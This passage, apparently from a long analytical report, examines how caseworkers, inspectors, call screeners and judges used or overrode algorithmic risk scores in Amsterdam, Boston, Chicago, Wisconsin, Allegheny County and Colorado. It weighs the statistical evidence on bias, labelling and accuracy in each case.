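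However, neither side had a good comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, and the procedure in the register fits that description. The caseworkers' results must then come from an earlier period, with different applicants. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct test.

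The model probably flagged too many applicants because investigation-worthy cases were overrepresented in its training files. They made up more than half of those files, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Suppose the true share among applicants was 5%, and the training files differed from ordinary applications only in that share. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 6% chance that the application was worth investigating. To flag only applications with at least a 50% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.95. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, and raising it would have been easy.

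The change in the direction of bias is harder to explain. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but the city never corrected for sex, and after reweighting the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. That pattern reversed in the pilot, which had different applicants and different people judging them. Staff may also have judged files differently once their decisions had consequences. A correction based on one year's files and one group of reviewers may not last.

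### What 1,600 applications cannot show

Chance could also have produced much of the gap between women and men. Suppose the pilot included 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged 49 women and 40 men. Women would then be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 18% less likely to 84% more likely. With four times as many wrong flags in each group, the interval would be roughly 1% to 47% more likely. The precision of the comparison therefore depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged, as well as on the 1,600 it scored.

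Rates of wrong flags are even harder to measure reliably for smaller groups. If one applicant in ten was a migrant woman, the pilot included about 160 of them, and a 5% rate of wrong flags would mean eight people. A difference of two or three people in either direction would determine whether the pilot appeared to show serious discrimination or none.

This made the city's condition for continuing almost impossible to meet. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications at the pilot's pace. With a wrong-flag rate of 5%, the margin of error on the comparison between men and women would still have been around 25%. Reducing it to 10% would have taken about 32,000 applications, or at least five years.

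More applications would not have fixed the labels either. The pilot judged the model by employees' verdicts, so if employees were too lenient with one group's paperwork, a larger pilot would have reduced random error but kept that bias. It would have been better to spend the extra year having two employees independently judge each of a few hundred random applications, flagged or not, without seeing the model's score. The city could then have measured how often employees agreed and found cases the model missed, without any home visits. It could have started measuring agreement in 2019, before training a model.

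### Going back to caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city council backed him in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to make personal contact with residents.

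The decision returned the work to caseworkers, whose selections the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that returning to the old process was also a choice, because that process "has characteristics like bias". The critics did not dispute this, and Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always maintained that the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, and de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

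The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Bodaar, who had worked as a fraud investigator, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

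## Restaurant inspections: inspectors who could overrule the ranking

When Boston tested two computer rankings of restaurants in 2016, its health inspectors still made the final decision about where to go. They visited fewer than three in ten of the restaurants that only one of the rankings had recommended. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found that both rankings predicted health-code violations much better than the inspectors did, but that this gain did not fully carry over into the inspectors' decisions.

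### How the pilot worked

The detailed figures come from a 2022 draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues. Their earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies the city as Boston.

The department had 20 to 30 inspectors, who changed neighbourhoods every two years. They had to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered. They scored each inspection, giving one point for a minor defect such as standing water, two for a critical violation such as fruit flies, and five for a direct risk of illness such as poor refrigeration.

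The city compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect. In the first, inspectors listed the restaurants in their own area in the order they planned to visit them. The second ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet. The third used a random forest trained on past inspections and Yelp data, including review text, star ratings and price range. The model was one of the winning entries in a public contest that more than 700 people signed up for.

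The pilot ran for four two-week periods between 1 February and 25 March 2016. For each period, the city's data team took equal numbers of top-ranked restaurants from the three rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a random order. The city then asked inspectors to work down the list, so that they would have visited restaurants from each ranking at the same rate. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention an algorithm.

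The inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. The city therefore filled the lists for the last two periods with restaurants left over from earlier ones, so the three methods no longer had equal shares of the lists. Glaeser and colleagues got similar results when they used only the first two periods.

### What the inspectors found

The main analysis covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of them:

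| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or three methods | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

A higher score means more violations, and a difference of five points equals one more serious violation per restaurant. Restaurants picked using the random forest scored 5.0 points more than those the inspectors picked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.5. Restaurants picked using the past average scored 4.9 points more than the inspectors' picks, with an interval of 1.7 to 8.1.

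The algorithms' advantage is above 70% by these figures, but Glaeser and colleagues describe it as over 50%. The lower figure is a safer summary because the size of the advantage depends on which methods get credit for restaurants that several of them picked. If the inspectors also get credit for restaurants that both they and one algorithm picked, the advantage is about 60%. The 2019 version credited every method that had picked a restaurant and found an advantage of about 50%.

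The random forest beat the past average by only 0.15 points, but the comparison covers just 57 restaurants, and its confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 4.1 points better. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a simple average works, but weak evidence that Yelp data add nothing. Yelp data might still add little, because reviews don't cover everything inspectors check. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) found that New York reviews contained useful information about pests, spoiled food and food temperatures, but revealed little about less visible problems.

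If the restaurants that inspectors skipped were like the ones they visited, overriding the rankings led them to restaurants with fewer violations. Their 280 visits averaged 9.2 points. The average would have been about 10.3 if they had worked down the lists in order, and about 13, or 41% higher than the actual average, if they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm had ranked in its top 20. Inspectors skipped 70% of the restaurants that two or three methods had picked, the group with the most violations.

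### Whether the overrides served another purpose

An inspector might have good reasons to skip a dirty restaurant today, such as a long drive or another restaurant that nobody has checked for a year. When city staff asked inspectors why they had not followed the lists, the inspectors most often said that the recommendations ignored distance.

Glaeser and colleagues tested four such reasons:

- **Travel:** they compared the distance to each inspector's next stop with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant that an algorithm had picked. The unvisited restaurant was often closer.
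- **Overdue visits:** the inspectors' picks had gone 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the past average's picks and 153 for the random forest's. Neither difference was statistically significant.
- **Serious violations:** the algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at every level of severity, including the most serious.
- **Popular restaurants:** the inspectors' picks had slightly more Yelp reviews, but again the differences were not significant. The restaurants they actually visited had fewer reviews than those they skipped.

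The draft found little evidence that the overrides improved anything else. In the published article, Kim and colleagues are slightly more favorable to the inspectors. They conclude that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, but did not substantially improve on those recommendations overall.

These tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 28-day gap between the inspectors' picks and the random forest's has a confidence interval of very roughly −18 to 73 days, so the inspectors may have chosen restaurants that were two months more overdue than the model did. The draft also tested each aim separately, so an inspector whose route was slightly better on three aims might not show a clear improvement on any of them.

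Another possible explanation is that inspectors relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older and cheaper businesses. The restaurants that only inspectors picked were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 for the past average's picks and 1.7 for the random forest's. One in ten belonged to a chain, while none of the random forest's picks did. If inspectors used these rules, the rules worked poorly, since the inspectors' picks had the fewest violations.

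Algorithm aversion is a less likely explanation, because the city had not told inspectors that an algorithm was involved. Favouritism towards owners is also unlikely, because inspectors change neighbourhoods every two years.

### Other departments

Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years and then went back to its old system. To find out how common this was, Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, but all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

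The 2022 draft gives more detail on the first 29 departments, which covered 37 cities. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking, and every department that had tried a sophisticated one had replaced it with something simpler. The most common reasons departments gave for not using a ranking were a lack of data or technical skill, although all 29 had records of past inspections. Boston's results suggest that those records might have been enough to build a ranking.

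Managers argued that inspectors should have discretion because they know things a model doesn't account for. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections around the start of the season, when they are busier and more likely to fall behind on hygiene. Such local knowledge is useful, but a department could also add the baseball calendar to the model. In practice, many inspectors ignored the rankings. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations, and only four used them every week.

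### The restaurants that inspectors skipped

The pilot has a selective-labels problem, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. Inspectors may have recognised the worst kitchens among the algorithms' picks and visited only those, which would make the algorithms look better than they were. Studies of judges and child-abuse call screeners who overrule risk scores have a similar problem.

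Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had visited only the algorithms' highest-ranked picks and found that they had not. Among the restaurants inspectors visited, the algorithms' picks ranked about one place lower, on average, than the inspectors' own picks, and the algorithms' advantage was similar at every rank. This check is reassuring about selection by rank, but it cannot detect selection based on something only the inspector knew.

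For selection to explain the result, inspectors would have had to be very good at telling the worst restaurants among the algorithm's picks from the best. They visited 29 of the random forest's 108 picks, with an average score of 11.8. For all 108 to average 6.8, the same as the inspectors' picks, the 79 unvisited ones would have to average about 5. The inspectors' own rankings do not suggest that they were this good. Restaurants that both algorithms had picked averaged 14.9 points without the inspector's support and 15.8 with it, a small difference given the sample.

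A more serious concern is that the inspectors knew which restaurants they had ranked themselves, and the city had told them that the others were likely to have violations. An inspector who expects to find a problem may search more thoroughly. Some of the five-point gain could reflect this extra effort, but the pilot cannot show how much.

### When two inspectors see the same kitchen

A violation score also depends on which inspector assigns it. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, measured this in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. He randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to a peer-review programme. For 16 weeks, each of them spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspections, scored each restaurant separately and then discussed their differences.

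The two inspectors disagreed in 60% of these inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) explains that they cited different major items of the health code, even when they agreed on the risks to food. In one restaurant, for example, both inspectors saw Caesar dressing made with raw eggs but disagreed about whether it was a violation.

The rate overstates how much inspectors disagree, because one difference anywhere on a long form counts as a disagreement. If ten items were in question at each restaurant and inspectors agreed on each one 91% of the time, they would disagree about at least one item in 61% of inspections. The rate is also not corrected for chance, as Cohen's kappa would be, so it is not comparable with agreement on a single yes-or-no label. But these small differences still affect a restaurant's score, which adds up all the items.

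The county used the disagreements to identify confusing parts of the code and trained the peer-review group on them. Across more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups carried out alone, peer review increased the number of violations found by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent. The county made peer review permanent, although Ho and Elias report that inspectors still differed substantially.

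*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors returning for a second visit.

### What disagreement does to a ranking

Inconsistent inspectors affect both the labels a model learns from and the inspections used to test its ranking. Suppose a strict inspector and a lenient one each cover 100 restaurants, all in similar condition. The strict inspector finds critical violations at 40 and the lenient one at 3. A model whose only input is the inspector assigned to each restaurant will rank the strict inspector's restaurants first. Inspections in that order will find 40 of the 43 violations in the first half of the schedule, even though the model has no information about the condition of the kitchens.

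Something similar happened in Chicago, which began using a model to schedule inspections in 2015. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the share of inspections that found a critical violation ranged from 2.4% to 40.6% across groups. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that inspector group was the model's most influential variable. In a test on 1,637 inspections, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group among the first 234 visits.

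In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) checked whether those 99 restaurants were simply dirtier by looking at restaurants that inspectors from two or more groups had visited. They found that the differences came from the inspectors, not the restaurants. The strictest group worked mainly in the north and centre of the city, so the model would have scheduled inspections earlier there and later elsewhere.

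This also casts doubt on the model's main result. In the city's simulation, the model's schedule found critical violations about seven days sooner than the actual schedule had. But the simulation changed only the date of each inspection, not the inspector, so the strictest inspectors would have done most of their work at the start and then had little to do. If the city gave some of those restaurants to more lenient inspectors instead, many of the violations would probably go unrecorded. Singh and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory.

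Removing the inspector variable did not fully solve the problem, because the model could partly infer the inspector from other variables. Giving each group of inspectors its own list, and using the model only to order the restaurants within it, worked better. This removed most of the difference between groups and still found violations sooner than the original schedule.

Boston's pilot had this protection from the start. Each inspector received a separate list that included all three methods' picks, so a strict inspector would have raised the scores of all three. Inconsistent labels could still have made the algorithms less accurate, for example if a clean restaurant had a high past average because of one strict inspector. The algorithms beat the inspectors anyway. But a bias shared by past and present inspectors would make the algorithms look better than they are. Glaeser and colleagues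 noted in 2019 that both algorithms picked more restaurants serving ethnic cuisine than the inspectors did. If inspectors tend to judge these restaurants more harshly, the extra violations they record there will seem to confirm the ranking.

The best way to detect a bias that a department's inspectors share is to use a measure that does not depend on them. When King County introduced public restaurant ratings, it hired independent contractors to record unsafe practices without reporting them to the restaurants. After the ratings began, the county's inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but the contractors saw no appreciable change in the risks. A model retrained on the inspectors' records would have wrongly treated restaurants as safer than before.

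Food samples are another possible measure. In a trial in Hangzhou, China, in October 2024, officials planned 100 batches of samples by hand and another 100 with guidance from a model. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports violations in 11% of the model-guided batches and 9% of the manually planned ones. With so few batches, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 percentage points in favour of manual planning to 10 in favour of the model.

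### Two organisations check the same model in Wisconsin

Reviewers who agree on what they see can still disagree about whether it counts as a success. For *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025), Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues had two organisations test the same model in Wisconsin in February and March 2023. The model searched satellite images for manure that farmers had spread on fields in winter, when it is more likely to wash into streams and wells. One organisation was the state's Department of Natural Resources, which enforces the rules, and the other was the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group whose volunteers drove about 4,300 miles to look at fields from public roads.

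| | State agency | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 533 | 536 |
| Alerts followed up | 123 | 383 |
| Field visible from the road | – | 284 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |

The two organisations received mostly different alerts, because the agency wanted only fields where large farms had permission to spread manure at other times of year, and the group wanted fields near its volunteers. Among alerts with a model confidence score above 0.8, each still confirmed about 35%. Both followed up on only five of the same alerts, and they agreed on four. On the fifth, the agency confirmed manure, but the volunteer saw only snow, which may have fallen since.

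The agency's review made the alerts much more precise. Before sending anyone out, staff at its central office checked the images and discarded alerts that seemed to show shrubs, buildings or roads. Only 12% of all alerts led to confirmed manure, compared with 52% of those that passed this check. Among the alerts that passed, those with low confidence scores were right about as often as those with high ones, so the staff added information that the model's score did not contain. However, the study counted every discarded alert as a false alarm without a visit, so the number of real cases that staff discarded is unknown.

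The organisations came to opposite conclusions about the model's usefulness. The agency wanted to find violations, but only 11 of its 64 confirmed cases clearly broke the rules. The winter ban applies only in February and March, and only to farms with at least 1,000 "animal units", a measure of herd size. Most of the other cases involved smaller farms or manure that farmers said they had spread before 1 February. The researchers checked 27 of these farmers' claims against older satellite images and confirmed at least 18.

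The 533 alerts included 11 violations, so the model's precision for the agency was about 2%. Complaints usually reveal only one or two winter violations a year, so 11 was a large increase, but staff doubted that it justified the work. The advocacy group wanted to continue because it also sought to document legal spreading that could pollute water, so it counted every confirmed case as useful.

The model had learned from images that people had labelled for the presence of manure, but the agency needed to know whether a farm had broken the law. Relabelling the same images would not have solved this, because satellite images don't show how many cows a farmer owns. Older images could help rule out manure from January. The agency would still need staff who know the farms to tell large ones from small ones. One specialist, for example, dismissed an alert because the manure was solid and the only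 large farm nearby produced liquid manure.

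## Allegheny County and US bail courts: when overruling a score improves accuracy

Wisconsin's staff made their model's alerts more precise, while Boston's inspectors found fewer violations when they ignored the rankings. Studies of more serious decisions have also reached opposite conclusions about whether human judgment improves on a model. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff disregarded many risk scores that a technical fault had made too low. In the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm they could overrule.

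### Wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. One model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home and another whether someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the call also gets a mandatory flag, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

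The county later discovered that its database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values. A family with three earlier reports, for example, could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores that screeners had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

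Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but to only about 30% of the others. If screeners had simply followed the tool, calls showing the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores. The investigations mostly supported the screeners' choices. The county later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

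Screeners could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, where the correct history was still available. Many had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read those records themselves.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners sent investigators to 66% of all the calls that showed a mandatory flag, and to 57% of those that should not have had one. But Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a longer version of the study with the same main title, show how rare wrong flags were:

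| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Call should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Call should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the flags but wrongly added only 41. With so few calls, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it may not differ from 66%. The longer study also found a hint of automation bias. Wrongly flagged calls were somewhat more likely to lead to an investigation than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close these calls, which may have discouraged them from doing so, but they needed no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

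### What the fault can and cannot show

Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the features of a case whether its score would be wrong, so the fault was not a random experiment. Among calls with the same correct score, month, screener and type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the score on the screen was too low. A lower score should not make screeners more worried, so these families were probably at higher risk in ways that even the correct score did not capture. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore overstates how well screeners made up for the fault.

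The gap also doesn't show that screeners noticed anything wrong with a score, because someone who ignored the score would produce the same pattern. After the tool arrived, though, screeners investigated 77% of the calls that should have had a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. Surprisingly, they investigated calls that should have had a flag just as often when the fault had hidden it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that staff still saw fairly high scores on many of these calls, and that the tool may have made them pay more attention to family histories.

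The outcome data also have limits. An offer of services is a county employee's decision, not direct proof that a child was in danger, and nobody made that decision for the calls that screeners closed.

The overrides narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. If the tool had made the decisions at the same overall rate, the county would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. With screeners deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. The study cannot show which gap was closer to the real difference in need.

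### Counting errors corrected and errors introduced

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls and its model flags 300, of which 120 need an investigation. Another 35 calls that need one are among the 700 it does not flag. The model has made 215 errors: 180 needless flags and 35 missed children. Screeners then make 150 overrides:

| Override | Number | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
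| Close a flagged call | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Investigate an unflagged call | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 95 | 55 |

The overrides reduce errors from 215 to 175, so accuracy rises from 78.5% to 82.5%. Needless investigations fall from 180 to 135, but missed children rise from 35 to 40. If missing a child is more than nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the overrides have made things worse.

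The 50 extra investigations lower accuracy because 35 of them find nothing, so a county that judged its screeners on accuracy alone would discourage these investigations. But the other 15 find a child in need, which is six times the 5% rate expected from investigating unflagged calls at random. The extra investigations are worth making if missing a child in need is at least two and a half times as bad as a needless investigation.

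Part of the improvement may also come simply from investigating fewer families. Screeners investigated 250 families, while the model flagged 300. The county could have raised the model's threshold until it flagged only 250. If 10 of the 50 dropped calls needed an investigation, the model would then have made 185 errors. The higher threshold alone would account for 30 of the 40 errors that the overrides seemed to remove, and the screeners' skill would account for the other 10.

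A real county could not fill in this table, because it would not learn which of the 100 closed calls needed an investigation. Bail courts have the same problem of selective labels, since they do not learn whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

### How the bail study fills in the missing outcomes

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

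The researchers wanted to know how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did. They worked it out in five steps:

1. **Match the release rate.** If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm's version is to release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges had detained some of those people, so their outcomes are missing.
2. **Use the assignment of judges.** Among people arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge took the case, so the judges saw similar defendants. A judge who released everyone in the low-risk 80% would reveal the misconduct rate for the whole group.
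3. **Extrapolate to that judge.** If no judge released the whole group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate within it against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew the best straight line and read it off at 100%. For example, if misconduct was 12% for judges who released 80% of the group and 13% for those who released 90%, the line would give 14% for the whole group.
4. **Repeat for other cut-offs.** This gives the algorithm's misconduct rate across the range of release rates.
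5. **Compare.** The researchers subtracted the algorithm's misconduct rate from each judge's, at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates a judge's skill from leniency, as the comparison at 250 investigations did for the hotline. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm but wants to release more of them will have a difference of zero.

The method depends heavily on the line in the third step. Without it, the researchers could only calculate the two extremes, in which all the detained people would have behaved well or all would have behaved badly, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They therefore tried other ways of drawing the line. In one version, they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the outcomes most favorable to the judges. At least 87%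 of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges (95% confidence interval roughly 42% to 97%) would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

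The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, and it would have been an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. If these figures are exact, the judges detained people who were safer on average than the people they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

An unusually good algorithm does not explain these results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, cites AUROC figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, compared with nearly 0.92 for Flint's pipe model. Pretrial tools with scores in this range make many errors that judges could correct.

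The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the other judges do not seem to have given up accuracy for racial fairness.

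### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to grade each judge reliably, so the researchers split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained every judge with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. The stronger group therefore probably included some judges who also did worse than the algorithm.

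Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted by pretrial officers, such as a threat to a victim. They also set cash bail more often, although the risk report had no information about what the defendant could afford.

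Weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while that of stronger judges hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

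Experience did not clearly help. A career in law enforcement was the only background characteristic significantly linked to performance, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

### A bail trial that favoured the judges

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed bail hearings in which judges saw a risk tool's recommendation only in randomly selected cases. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and in just under 25% when they had.

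The trial gets round the missing outcomes in a neat way. An error is either releasing someone without cash bail who then offends, or imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended. Nobody can observe errors of the second kind, but the total error rate equals

*b* + 2*r* − *q*

where *b* is the share of defendants given cash bail, *r* is the share released without it who then offended, and *q* is the share who would offend if everyone were released without it. The court records give *b* and *r*. *q* is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same on average whether or not the judge saw the recommendation, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other.

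Seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people.

The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and judges imposed it in about 25%. Because most defendants do not offend, a rule that recommends cash bail more often will make more errors, even if it ranks defendants by risk equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. Dane County's judges were right to reject many of the tool's recommendations, but a higher threshold for cash bail might have produced much of the same improvement.

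### A faulty input and a sound prediction

Allegheny's screeners often had evidence that contradicted the score. They did not need to be skilled forecasters to see that a low score did not fit a long file of earlier reports. Bail judges had much less information. They usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the facts behind the score and a few others, such as whether the person was homeless. Rereading a record will seldom improve on a score that already summarises it reasonably well.

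Both findings could hold for the same people. Nobody tested whether Allegheny's screeners would have beaten a correctly calculated score, and they might have done worse than it, as most of the judges did. The judges might have noticed the error if a man with 20 arrests had received the lowest possible score.

Staff can compensate for wrong scores without exposing the fault that produced them. More than three-quarters of the scores in the Allegheny data differed from the recalculated ones, usually only slightly. A screener who overrode a wrong score could protect that family, but the next family's score would still be wrong. Agencies would find such a fault more dependably by regularly recalculating a sample of scores from the original records.

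It is less clear whether the tool should have displayed its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff might then have spotted the zeros, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the data system. They also wonder whether screeners who had never worked without the score would have done as well. A county could test this by occasionally giving new staff practice calls with deliberately wrong scores.

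For ordinary overrides, it seems sensible to ask staff for a specific fact that the model lacks or has wrong. "The database lists three earlier reports and the model counted none" is a good reason, while "this one worries me" is a poor one. This rule is untested, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides help. The rule could block some good overrides, because experienced staff cannot always explain what they have noticed.

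### How many overrides to allow

If most overrides do harm, a city might limit how many each employee can make. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides when placing homeless households. The best rule is to override only if the gain today is larger than the expected value of saving the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two placements to make. Half the time an override would achieve nothing, and the other half it would add an average of 60 days of stable housing. Saving it for the second placement is worth 30 days on average, so she should use it now only if today's household would gain more than that. If a few households would gain far more than the rest, she should usually wait for one of them, but if most would gain about the same, she can use her overrides early.

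The study compares this theory with placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on the placements and counted every departure from it as an override. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays. When places opened up in transitional housing, caseworkers became less likely to choose an emergency shelter for households that the tree assigned to transitional housing. The records don't show whether households were better off when caseworkers departed from their usual pattern.

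A city cannot use the theory to decide how many overrides to allow. The theory assumes that the caseworker knows exactly what each override would gain and never makes a harmful one, so a larger allowance can only help. The bail study gives a better reason for a limit, but also a reason to doubt that one limit would suit everyone, because stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. A uniform cap would therefore block good overrides along with bad ones.

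It would be more precise to give reviewers with better track records more freedom to overrule the score. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after adjusting for noise. That is high enough to be useful, but the analysis required at least 100 cases per judge in each half, and a small housing department may take years to collect that many decisions from one employee.

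## Child protection in Colorado: a randomised trial of social workers with a risk score

In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers decide together which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, whereas bail judges decide alone, usually in under five minutes. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which teams could see a computer's risk score for some families but not for others. Children in the families whose scores were shown later made 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the other families. Surprisingly, showing the score did not lead teams to investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores.

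### What the score covered

Each weekday morning, three or four teams drawn from a pool of about 170 workers go through the reports received since their last meeting. One member looks up records while another types notes into a shared document, and the team must decide unanimously. Teams send an investigator to about 30% of families, and many of the others never learn that anyone reported them.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the predicted chance that the county would move a child into foster care within two years. Its developers, at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, trained the model on about 500,000 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. With several hundred inputs, some weights will reflect chance patterns in the training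 data. The developers therefore used the lasso, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving only the more useful inputs. The model ranks children fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76.

The chance of removal rises unevenly with the score, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The screen showed these percentages, but teams seem to have discussed only the score.

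The team could look up nearly all the model's inputs in existing records, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection. The model did not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports does not reach the state's servers. Only the team had the allegation, any criminal records and its members' memories of earlier investigations.

A team could not legally have based its decision on the score alone. State law requires a team to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a score of 1. It prohibits an investigation if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect, no matter how long the family's file is.

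### How the trial worked

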